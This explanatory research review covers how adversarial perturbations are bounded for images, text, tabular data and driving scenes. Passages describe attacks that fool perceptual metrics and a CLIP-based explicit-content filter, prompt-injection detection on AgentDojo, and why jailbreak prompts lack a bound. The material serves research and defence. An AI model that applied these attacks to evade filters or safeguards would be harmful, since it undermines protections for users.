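With an L1 bound of 12 and an L∞ bound of 8/255, the guaranteed L2 distance is 0.61, far below the L2 bound of 1.5. E-AT doesn't train on L2 attacks, so its model has little protection against L2 perturbations between 0.61 and 1.5.

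Without the L2 test, union accuracy at the larger bounds could be as high as 41.0% for E-AT and 43.4% for RAMP. With it, RAMP leads by almost 12 points. E-AT has the highest L1 accuracy at these bounds and is 9 points more accurate than RAMP on unaltered images. E-AT's union score shows a serious weakness only if an L2 bound of 1.5 belongs beside the other two bounds. The norms alone don't determine whether it does, which is one reason to want a perceptual distance that puts such bounds on a common scale.

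### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness instead of individual pixels. For greyscale images it works as follows:

1. Take a small window, often 11×11 pixels, at the same position in both images.
2. Compute the mean brightness in each window (μ and μ*), the variances (σ² and σ*²), and the covariance c, which is high when the two windows get brighter and darker in the same places.
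3. Combine them into a score:

   (2μμ* + k₁)(2c + k₂) / ((μ² + μ*² + k₁)(σ² + σ*² + k₂))

4. Move the window across the image and average the scores.

The first factors in the numerator and denominator compare brightness, and the others compare contrast and pattern. The constants k₁ and k₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009, keep the score stable where the image is dark or flat. Identical images score 1, so a bound on SSIM is a minimum score.

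SSIM can distinguish between changes that are the same size in every Lp norm. In a window with a mean brightness of 0.5, brightening every pixel by 8/255 gives an SSIM of 0.998. Raising or lowering each pixel by that amount at random gives about 0.96 if the window has a strong texture (a standard deviation of 0.1) and about 0.53 if it is nearly flat (0.01). This order is plausible, since noise is much harder to see in grass than against a clear sky.

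### LPIPS

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares images by the features that a neural network computes from them. The network is usually AlexNet or something similar, already trained to classify photographs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run both images through the network and record the outputs of five layers. At each position in a layer, these form a list of numbers, one for each feature.
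2. Scale each list to a length of 1.
3. Subtract the two lists for each position, square the differences, and multiply each by a weight for that feature.
4. Add up the results at each position, average over the positions in a layer, and add the layers together.

Suppose a position has two features, with values (3, 4) in the original image and (4, 3) in the altered one. Scaling each to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With weights of 0.5 and 0.1, this position contributes 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.024 to the distance. If the altered values were (6, 8) instead, it would contribute nothing, because they also scale to (0.6, 0.8).

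The weights in LPIPS are fitted to reproduce human judgements in a dataset called BAPPS. People saw a small patch of a photograph with two distorted versions of it and chose the version closer to the original.

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) writes LPIPS as the squared Euclidean distance between two lists of features. For a 64×64 colour image, each list has 31,872 entries, more than the image's 12,288 pixel values. Bounding LPIPS therefore confines the features to an ordinary L2 ball, but the corresponding set of images has a complicated shape, and no simple formula projects a perturbation back into it. LPIPS is also not strictly a metric, because squaring breaks the triangle inequality and two different images can have the same features, which makes the distance between them zero.

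In 2021, Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi built a defence called perceptual adversarial training on this kind of distance. It works like ordinary adversarial training, except that the attack searches among images within a fixed perceptual distance of the original. They supported this choice with a study in which the distance agreed well with people's judgements of whether a perturbation was visible.

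### Perceptual distances at the usual bounds

Several recent studies measured both scales on the same images. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, built a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. They attacked each of 24,000 images, 4,800 of them real, at three L∞ bounds against seven detectors at once. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked models that answer questions about images and compared their perturbations with two harmless edits.

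| Change | Source | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality JPEG compression | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack, L∞ 8/255 | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop, then resizing | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| Attack, L∞ 8/255 | Eddoubi and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Attack, L∞ 16/255 | Eddoubi and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.63 |
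| Attack, L∞ 32/255 | Eddoubi and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Measured by LPIPS, an attack at 8/255 changes an image about as much as cropping two pixels and resizing. Measured by SSIM, the crop is a much larger change than the attack, because the content has moved and the windows being compared no longer line up. Neither metric suits someone who wants to permit slight reframing but not the attack, because neither gives the crop a smaller distance.

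These are averages, and individual images vary widely. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' data, LPIPS reached 0.385 for one image at the same bound. Eddoubi and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.07 around their mean of 0.09. They also caution that a perturbation with a low value may still be visible to people.

LPIPS does not rise in proportion to the L∞ bound. Because it squares the change in the features, it would quadruple each time the bound doubled if the features changed in proportion to the pixels. In RAID, it rises by a factor of 2.7 from 8/255 to 16/255 and by 1.7 from 16/255 to 32/255. The damage to detectors also slows as the bound grows. Eddoubi and colleagues did not use the detector DDA to make the attacks. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random generated image above a random real one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The score fell from 0.93 without an attack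 to 0.52 at 8/255, 0.34 at 16/255 and 0.16 at 32/255. The largest drop came from the first step, which also had the smallest increase in LPIPS.

Perceptual distance depends as much on the type of perturbation as on the bound. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) compares methods that alter photographs of faces so that models trained on them learn little. At the same L∞ bound of 8/255, LPIPS was 0.104 for a method that adds fine grain, 0.161 for one that adds broad, smooth patterns, and 0.240 for a third, which equals RAID's average at twice the bound. SSIM was nearly the same for the first two methods, at 0.912 and 0.917, and was slightly better for the second, even though its LPIPS was worse.

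LPIPS also varies within an L1 ball. When Shirian and colleagues capped the largest change in L1 attacks at 8/255, the median LPIPS of one attack fell from 0.0041 to 0.0025, while its success rate fell only from 90.1% to 88.6%. An L1 attacker can therefore often choose a perturbation that is milder by these metrics, but an L1 bound alone gives no reason to do so.

### Wasserstein distance and small rotations

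People hardly notice some changes, such as the crop, that many pixel-based distances count as large. For example, a greyscale picture might show a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 32 pixels tall, on a black background. Moving the line one pixel to the right changes 64 pixels by the full range, which gives an L∞ distance of 1 and an L2 distance of 8. Moving it ten pixels gives the same distances.

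Wasserstein distance treats brightness as material to transport, and multiplies the amount moved by how far it travels. It uses the same idea as the optimal-transport limit on robust accuracy, but applies it to the pixels of one image instead of the probabilities of two classes. If we divide by the total brightness, the distance is 1 when the line moves one pixel and 10 when it moves ten. Both images must have the same total brightness, so the method can't measure a uniform brightening without adjustment.

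For rotations and shifts, researchers usually bound the movement itself, in degrees or pixels. An attacker limited to shifts of up to three whole pixels in each direction has only 49 options, so an evaluator can try them all. An Lp ball contains too many images to try every one.

### Attacks on the metric itself

A learned metric is a neural network, so small perturbations can fool it, just as they can fool the classifiers it is meant to help test. This follows from the result that a perfectly aligned metric would also be a perfect classifier. When the metric is fooled, a bound on it may permit images that look quite different from the original and exclude ones that look the same.

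Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested perceptual metrics under attack on the NIGHTS dataset. Each item has a reference image and two others, and the metric should pick the one that people consider more similar to the reference. The attacker slightly alters the reference to reverse the metric's choice.

Several of the metrics they compared use CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It turns each image into a list of numbers, and the angle between two lists gives the distance. DreamSim combines CLIP-style models with another vision model and fits them to human judgments of image similarity. R-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS trained on attacked images. LipSim is a Lipschitz-constrained network trained to imitate DreamSim, so it has L2 certificates. Croce and colleagues made robust CLIP by training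 CLIP further against L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Metric | Unaltered | L∞ 4/255 | L2 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim (most robust version) | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
| Robust CLIP, also trained on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% |

A metric that always picked the first of the two images would score about 50%, and no attack could lower that. R-LPIPS scores below 50% under both attacks, and LipSim does so under L∞. Robust CLIP stays well above 50%. It also agrees with people more often than ordinary CLIP does on unaltered images, although adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that people don't use when they compare images.

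The robust metrics do much worse on BAPPS, the dataset of distorted patches. They all score between 71% and 75% without an attack, and about 30% or less with one. The task is harder because the differences between the patches are subtle, but a metric used to limit adversarial perturbations has to measure subtle differences.

A second experiment shows that, with ordinary CLIP as the metric, a small change can make two images with completely different content count as close. This is nearer to the failure that would undermine a perceptual bound. Croce and colleagues built a filter that labels a photograph as sexually explicit or safe according to its nearest neighbour among 1,500 labelled images, some of which formed a middle category. They then altered explicit photographs by up to 8/255 to bring them closer to safe ones. With ordinary CLIP, 89.0% of the altered photographs ended up nearest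 to a safe image, and the filter's accuracy on explicit photographs fell from 91.6% to 4.2%. With a robust version of CLIP, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 75.0%.

Robust metrics are a good reply to the objection that anyone can fool a learned metric, but someone still has to choose a norm and a bound to build them. Croce and colleagues chose an L∞ bound of 4/255 to train robust CLIP, and LipSim's certificates hold within an L2 ball. A developer who adopts such a metric to avoid choosing a norm still depends on the norm and bound that its makers chose.

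### Perturbation types unseen in training

A developer can't list every change that an attacker might make, so it matters whether robustness extends to types of change that the training left out. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), an early study that tested each attack at many sizes, found that it often doesn't. Training against elastic deformations, which stretch and bend a picture, gave little protection against some other types and at times made models more vulnerable to them. The study also suggests that training against L2 attacks may be a better general choice than training against L∞ attacks, although L∞ is more common.

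Robust CLIP's L2 results test robustness to an unseen attack type, because its training used only L∞ attacks. On NIGHTS, its accuracy was almost as high under L2 as under L∞. On BAPPS, accuracy fell from 26.8% under L∞ to 15.8% under L2, and from 19.0% to 6.0% for a version trained without labels. L2 is a fairly mild choice of unseen attack, though. On a 224×224 image, an L∞ perturbation of 4/255 can have an L2 length of 6.1. Many L2 perturbations of length 3.0 therefore lie inside the L∞ ball used in training.

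Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi tested perceptual adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using five kinds of attack that included recolouring and small spatial distortions. Their models were not trained on any of the five, yet they more than doubled the union accuracy of the next best method. This is plausibly because a perceptual ball contains moderate changes of many kinds, so the set used in training partly overlapped with the new attacks. An Lp ball excludes most spatial changes, because moving a sharp edge by one pixel takes an image far outside it.

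## Text, prompts and other inputs without a natural norm

Every distance described so far compares images, whose pixels can change by small amounts, and most need two images of the same size. Text can't change by small amounts in this way. A language model reads a sentence as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with an identification number. The numbers are arbitrary, so token 501 need not be closer in meaning to token 502 than to token 40,000, and subtracting one sentence's numbers from another's doesn't usefully measure how much the sentences differ. Sentences also differ in length, and inserting one word at the start shifts all the others. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) call Lp bounds fundamentally incompatible with such sequences in *AdaptDel*.

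Text has no equivalent of an invisible change either. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that a reader can always tell two different texts apart if they are side by side. They sort the limits that researchers use instead into four kinds:

- meaning, which the change must preserve
- grammar, in which the change must not introduce errors
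- overlap, which limits how many characters or words differ
- suspicion, meaning that a reader should not notice that someone has altered the text.

The attacker's situation determines which limits apply. Someone who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs to keep the grammar correct, while people who share a pirated document know about the alterations and don't mind them. Preserving the meaning usually preserves the right answer, but replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a sentence and changes the answer if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

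### Edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. The version that allows all three operations is the Levenshtein distance. One can count edits in characters, words or tokens. Take the sentence "The treatment is safe for children" and three altered versions:

| Altered sentence | Word edits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
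| The treatment is unsafe for children | 1 | Reversed |
| The treatmnet is safe for childern | 2 | Same |
| Children can take this treatment safely | 6 | Nearly the same |

The reversal is the smallest of the three changes, so any bound that permits the misspellings or the paraphrase also permits the reversal. Counting characters doesn't help, because the reversal takes only two character edits, compared with four for the misspellings.

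### Similarity between embeddings

A neural network can turn a word or a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖₂ · ‖v‖₂)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.96. With this measure, the limit on the attacker is a minimum similarity instead of a maximum distance.

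Morris and colleagues show that if all embeddings have length 1, a minimum cosine similarity of c is equivalent to a maximum Euclidean distance of √(2 − 2c). A minimum of 0.98 therefore keeps the embedding of the altered text within an L2 distance of 0.2 from that of the original. This constraint uses an ordinary norm but applies it to a network's output, as perceptual metrics do for images.

How well the distance between embeddings reflects similarity in meaning depends on the network that produces them. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar sentences ("a good film", "a bad film"), so their embeddings can be close together. Attacks that swap synonyms often use "counter-fitted" word embeddings, which push synonyms together and antonyms apart.

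### How people set the thresholds

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers proposed as a minimum. In one film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, which is arguably correct for the new wording.

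The researchers then used human judgements to choose stricter thresholds:

1. People rated pairs of words on whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. From these ratings, the researchers set a minimum similarity of 0.9 between a word and its replacement. TextFooler's minimum was 0.5.
2. With that limit in place, the researchers generated altered texts at minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99. Ten people rated each of 100 texts at every level, and at 0.98 their average answer was "agree".

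The researchers added a grammar checker and reran TextFooler's search under the new limits. They attacked BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned for each task. Success is the share of attacked texts on which the search fooled the model.

| Dataset | Meaning preserved, before | After | Attack success, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
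| Rotten Tomatoes (single sentences) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | | | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | | | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Attack success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the word threshold. On Yelp, removing that threshold raised success from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it to 22.9% and removing the grammar checker raised it to only 5.8%.

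Different limits had also distorted comparisons between attacks. The TextFooler paper had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, but that lead came from TextFooler's looser limits. Under identical limits, GeneticAttack's search was slightly better, succeeding 95.0% of the time to TextFooler's 91.1% with the loose thresholds and 12.0% to 10.6% with the strict ones.

The threshold of 0.98 is less precise than it looks, because on average fewer than six of the ten raters gave the same answer about a text. The wording of the question also mattered, since people asked how "similar" two texts are tend to give high scores when the texts share many words, even if the meanings differ. The threshold also applies to only one sentence-embedding network, and another network would need its own.

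Low attack success under these limits doesn't mean BERT is robust to every change that preserves meaning. The search only swaps single words, so it never tries a paraphrase like the one about children taking the treatment safely. Human attackers also did better than these figures suggest. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants who changed words by hand fooled a classifier 49% of the time, even when told to preserve the sentiment and keep the text natural. The experiments differ, but an automatic search inside tight thresholds may well miss changes that people would accept.

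### Certificates for edit distance

For text, randomised smoothing deletes words instead of adding noise to pixels. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes each element of a sequence with probability p before each vote. *CERT-ED* (2024) applies this method to text tokens and trains the underlying classifier on texts with random deletions, so that it learns to classify texts with missing tokens.

The proof is simplest for substitutions. If an attacker replaces r tokens, there is a probability of pʳ that the random deletions remove all of them. What is left is then exactly what would have been left of the original text. The attack can therefore change at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes. If the top class had a share μ, it keeps at least μ − 1 + pʳ, and *RS-Del* proves that this also holds for insertions and deletions. With two classes, the answer is safe while this is above one half, so the certified radius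 is

r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p, rounded down

With a deletion probability of p = 0.9 and a vote share of μ = 0.95, the certified radius is five edits. At the same vote share, the radius is zero for p = 0.5 and 59 edits for p = 0.99. A large radius therefore requires deleting almost all tokens. At p = 0.9, a 20-token sentence keeps two tokens on average, which is rarely enough to classify it, while a 500-token article keeps 50.

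Huang and colleagues therefore let the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. This complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts or deletes tokens also changes the rate. Their method has to check every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that the radius allows. They report that the median number of texts a certificate covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. For a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an increase of that size can come from about five extra edits, because each of the first several edits multiplies the number of texts covered by more than a million.

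As with images, a certificate can cover inputs whose right answer has changed. If a model is certified against even one word edit on "The treatment is safe for children", it must give the same answer when "safe" becomes "unsafe". This matters little when sorting long news articles by topic, since changing five words seldom changes the topic. For tasks where one word can decide the answer, any radius above zero is too large for some texts.

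### Attacker cost and preserved function

Tables of data have numbers to subtract, but the numbers are in different units. In a loan application, an L2 distance would add squared euros to squared years. Rescaling the columns fixes the units, but it ignores how hard each value is to change. Seshia and colleagues define μ as any cost function on perturbations, of which a norm is only the usual choice. One simple cost is

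cost(δ) = c₁·|δ₁| + c₂·|δ₂| + … + c_d·|δ_d|

where each c is the price of changing a value by one unit, and is infinite for a value that the applicant can't change. The bound α is then an amount of money or time. Suppose closing a credit card takes one hour and forging evidence of an extra €1,000 of income takes ten. An applicant with 12 hours could close two cards and add €1,000, but could not add €2,000. The price can also depend on the direction. Overstating an income requires evidence and understating it may not, which no norm can express, because a norm gives δ and −δ the same size.

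Some requirements need no bound. Seshia and colleagues give the example of monotonicity. A lender might expect a model that approves one applicant to also approve an otherwise identical applicant who earns more. Monotonicity can also protect a malware detector. If the detector's score can only rise when a file gains content, an attacker can't lower it by padding the file with harmless material, however much they add.

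For malware, the admissible set contains the altered files that behave like the original, whatever their distance from it. Membership is hard to check because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave identically. Testers can run the altered file and compare its behaviour with the original's, but this can miss differences. Alternatively, they can allow only edits that they know can't affect behaviour, but this excludes changes that a real attacker could make.

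### Distances between driving scenes

Pixel distances also exaggerate small movements in a road scene, such as the car ahead shifting half a metre sideways. Seshia and colleagues describe the scene by a list of parameters s, such as the positions of cars, pedestrians and cyclists. A renderer R turns the list into an image. Robustness then means that, for any two scenes s and s′,

s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

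A model should give similar answers for similar scenes, however much the images differ. The tester can define "similar" with a norm and a bound on changes to the scene's parameters, for example by keeping every vehicle within 0.5 metres of its original position. Because the tester specifies where everything is, they know the correct answer for each altered image without assuming that it matches the original's.

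Someone still has to decide how many metres of movement count as equal to one degree of rotation. The test also covers only scenes that the renderer can draw, and a network may respond differently to real photographs. Seshia and colleagues described the early work on such scene spaces as very preliminary.

Dreossi and colleagues describe attacks whose success depends on how the whole vehicle behaves, not on the classifier's output alone. For instance, an automatic braking system should keep a minimum distance from obstacles whenever the car is moving. A misclassified image counts as a failure only if it leads the system to break that rule, so overlooking a distant parked car may not matter. The attacks also search for a varied set of failures by trying to make the distance between failing scenes large, so α no longer limits the distance from an original.

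### Bounds on embeddings and internal features

A developer who wants to train a text model against perturbations can put the norm ball around the text's embedding instead of the text itself. Embeddings are continuous, so the gradient attacks used on images work there.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (August 2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, do this for a detector of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. The detector checks each sentence and removes the ones it classifies as malicious. It represents each sentence by two blocks of 1,024 numbers. The first is the embedding of the sentence alone, and the second is the change that the sentence makes to the joint embedding of the user's request and the whole document. A small network classifies the sentence from these 2,048 numbers.

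During adversarial training, the researchers perturb the numbers for malicious sentences within an L∞ ball. Each block b has its own radius:

α_b = 0.25 · m_b

Here m_b is the mean absolute value of the features in that block, computed once over 24,665 training examples. If the mean is 0.04, each feature in the block can move by up to 0.01. Each block has a separate radius so that a block with large values doesn't set the scale for one with small values. For a sentence whose features have the average size, the perturbation's L2 length is at most a quarter of the block's, so the cosine similarity between the old and new blocks stays above 0.96.

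The rule fits the ball to the scale of the features, not to measured differences between paraphrases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that points inside the ball need not be the embedding of any text. The ball may also exclude a rewritten instruction with the same purpose and include a sentence with a different meaning. A proof that the detector is robust throughout the ball would therefore not show that it withstands every one-word change, for example, unless someone also checked that all the resulting texts fall inside the ball.

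The ball can still be useful for training. Liu and colleagues compared training their detectors on perturbed features with training them on actual paraphrases, and varied the share of training, α, that used altered examples. They tested the detectors on real text, with another language model rewriting each malicious instruction over six rounds and using each result to guide the next. The agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the benchmark was AgentDojo.

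| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% |
| Detector, ordinary training | 57.6% | 8.0% |
| Feature perturbations, 1% share | 49.4% | 4.2% |
| Paraphrases, 1% share | 50.5% | 3.8% |
| Feature perturbations, 5% share | 44.0% | 2.1% |
| Paraphrases, 5% share | 41.7% | 0.0% |

Feature perturbations gave about as much protection as real paraphrases, with a similar drop in completed tasks. The drop was much larger on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark. A 5% share of feature perturbations cut attack success there from 8.6% to 2.9%, but completed tasks fell from 36.7% to 7.0%. With the smallest share, 0.1%, more attacks succeeded and fewer tasks were completed than with ordinary training. The researchers kept the radius at 25% throughout, so these results don't show whether another value would have worked better.

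A bound in one embedding can also permit large movements in another. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, analyse an attacker who measures similarity with one network while the classifier under attack uses a different one. For small changes within a distance α in the attacker's network, the classifier's embedding can move by up to

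α · √λ

where λ is the largest ratio of squared movement in the classifier's network to squared movement in the attacker's. With α = 0.1 and λ = 9, the classifier's embedding can move by 0.3. A text whose embedding lies 0.35 from the decision boundary is then safe. At 0.25 the answer may change, provided that a permitted change moves the embedding far enough towards the boundary. If the attacker's network doesn't register a change that the classifier's does, λ has no upper limit. The analysis treats paraphrases as a continuous range around the text, so its guarantees apply to that approximation and not directly to real sentences.

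### Prompts with no original

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its safeguards should prevent. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why such prompts have no natural bound. Attacks on images need a bound because changing the picture too much can change the right answer. But a model that should never explain how to build explosives should refuse regardless of the prompt. The model fails if any prompt obtains the explanation, so there is no original prompt x from which to measure a distance. Prompt injection does have an original, the document without the attacker's text, but the attacker can usually insert anything.

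Evaluators therefore often limit the attacker's effort, by counting attempts or queries to the model. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, 9.6% for ten, 63% for a hundred and more than 99.9% for a thousand. A success rate reported without the number of attempts is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do. A larger k, like a larger α, cannot lower the attacker's success rate, so one can plot success against k much like a robustness curve.

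Counting attempts is less precise than measuring pixel distance, however, because attackers learn from failure, as in the six rounds of rewriting, and ten attempts by an expert are not equivalent to ten random ones. The count also leaves out any practice on a different model. Still, a company can enforce a limit on queries to its own service, whereas nobody can make an attacker stay within a bound of 8/255.

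### Whether progress is still measurable

Rando and colleagues argue that progress is harder to measure on language models than on images, partly because attacks no longer have a bound. Lp robustness was never sufficient for security, but it let researchers compare methods on the same problem. Without a bound on prompts, two papers may test quite different attackers.

Judging success is also harder. Many evaluations use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and some count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while letting through harmful answers that the judge also fails to detect. Searching for attacks is less reliable too, because gradients are much less useful on discrete text. People still find stronger attacks than automated methods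 do, so a low success rate may reflect the testers' limited skill. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to reproduce.

Rando and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that researchers have moved from an artificial problem to the real one, and could define bounded text problems if they wanted to. For instance, they could limit an attacker to adding a 20-token prefix. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ such prefixes, which is too many to try but still a well-defined set. Researchers have largely avoided such limits.

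Another reply is that preventing one kind of output should be easier than classifying every input correctly. Rando and colleagues answer that even defining what the model must never produce is hard, because an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They respond to the observation that newer models are harder to attack by saying that typical attacks may fail more often while worst-case robustness has barely improved. They recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, and that papers with the scientific aim use narrow, formal problems.

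A fixed bound gives less clarity than this comparison suggests, though the case for formal problems is reasonable. The ranking of image defences changes with α, and on MNIST the usual L∞ bound lets an attacker change which digit people see. Success is also easier to measure in some text problems than in others. In tests of prompt injection, an evaluator can check whether the agent sent the email or moved the money, without asking a model to judge harm. Rando and colleagues accept that the goal is often clear in such cases, though the attacker can still use any text.

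## Ways of choosing the bound

A fixed bound makes results comparable, but the rules used to choose it give values that differ by a factor of up to 27 for L∞ perturbations of photographs.

| Rule | Question | L∞ bound for photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | What did earlier papers use? | Usually 4/255 or 8/255 |
| Visibility | Would people notice the change? | Between about 2/255 and 4/255 |
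| Class distance | How close do images from different classes come? | 27/255 for CIFAR-10 |
| Success rate | How often does an attack fool a reference model? | Depends on the model |
| Sensor precision | Could the camera have recorded the difference? | 1/255 |

### Convention

Most researchers reuse a bound from earlier papers. For MNIST, large L∞ bounds go back at least to the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues based on the digits' nearly black-and-white pixels. The same reasoning would support 0.3 or even 0.4, because if ink is 1 and background is 0, splitting the pixels at 0.5 recovers the digit after any change smaller than 0.5. Yet with a bound of 0.4, a person with an image editor can usually change the digit.

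Mądry and colleagues used bounds of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but gave no reason for either number. They said the ball was meant to capture images that look similar, and they called more comprehensive notions of similarity an important direction for research. Others adopted their settings anyway. *ME-Net* (2019), which proposes a defence, copied their network, bound of 0.3 and step size of 0.01 for its MNIST experiments.

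The bounds for larger photographs have shrunk over time. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) ran experiments at 16/255 and illustrated attacks at 32/255, while RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues apply one bound to models that take images of different sizes because L∞ limits each pixel value separately. That is a good reason to use the same bound for every model, but it doesn't favour 4/255 over 2/255 or 16/255.

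The origin of the L2 bound of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 is harder to trace. Maini and colleagues were already using it in 2019. The simplest rule for matching the two norms, which *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses, multiplies the L∞ bound by √d. For an L∞ bound of 8/255, this gives an L2 bound of 1.74, not 0.5.

Even the conventional bounds vary between papers. In 2020, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues listed 0.1 as the typical L∞ bound for MNIST, a third of Mądry and colleagues' value. They listed 0.005, or about 1.3/255, for a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

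Some papers give reasons for their bounds, but the reasons don't narrow the choice much. *QShield* (2026), which tests a defence based on quantum circuits, picks a bound for each dataset to balance the strength of the attack against how hard it is to see, though it still explains the larger MNIST bound by the digits being nearly black and white. A larger bound makes an attack both stronger and easier to see, so many values could count as a balance unless one specifies how visible the attack may be.

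Researchers who use a conventional bound can compare a new defence with old ones, and they lose that comparison if they choose a new bound for each paper. Testing at a second value as well has little downside by comparison. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 throughout and repeats part of the work at 8/255. Robust networks trained at the larger bound were slightly less accurate on ordinary test images, but the overall trends stayed the same. A check like this can show whether a conclusion depends on the bound, but not whether either value suits medical images.

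### Visibility

Many papers call their perturbations imperceptible without testing this on people. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran such a test with 330 people whom they recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. The procedure had three steps:

1. Participants saw an unaltered picture and one perturbed at an L∞ bound of 8/255, so that they knew what to look for.
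2. They saw a second pair in which the altered picture had a bound of only 1/255, as a warning that some changes would be hard to spot.
3. They then judged 50 pictures, one at a time, as perturbed or not. These were ten photographs of birds, each in five versions: unaltered, and perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

The photographs came from a pool of 1,000 images of 224×224 pixels, five for each of 200 species. The attacks targeted one of two networks. Each level received about 3,300 judgements.

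People almost always missed the smallest perturbations. They noticed those of 4/255 and above more than half the time, and at 8/255 they were right over 80% of the time. To set a bound from these results, a developer has to decide how often people may notice a perturbation. If the limit is half the time, the bound lies between 2/255 and 4/255.

Guessing can't explain the result at 8/255. Four in five of the pictures were perturbed, so someone who always answered "perturbed" would have scored well, but would also have labeled the pictures altered by 1/255 as perturbed. The participants knew that some pictures had been altered, had seen examples, and saw the same bird in several versions, so a person glancing at a single photograph for another purpose would presumably notice less. The figures also may not apply to CIFAR-10's tiny images, or to attacks that produce smoother or coarser patterns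 at the same bound.

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small perturbations are more dangerous than large ones, especially where a human operator could spot an altered image, and that 8/255 may be too visible for a successful attack. This view also favours their own training method, which leaves the most important parts of each training image unperturbed. On the wider of their two CIFAR-10 networks, that method is 1.2 points more accurate than ordinary adversarial training at 1/255 and 9 points less accurate at 8/255.

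People can also notice a change without being misled by it. Most people can see the grain that an attack at 8/255 adds to a photograph of a bird and still recognise the bird. A bound chosen to keep changes invisible therefore tends to be smaller than one chosen only to preserve the true class, and a model that is robust only within the smaller bound can fail on pictures that people would classify easily.

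### Attackers who don't need to hide

The visibility rule assumes that the attacker loses if someone notices. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service where that was so, and could not find a convincing one. They sort attackers by what limits them:

| What the attacker has to do | Example |
|---|---|
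| Alter a given input so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Alter a given input but keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Produce any input that looks or sounds ordinary | Disguising a face while security guards watch |
| Produce any input that carries certain content | Sending spam as an image, or getting malware past a detector |
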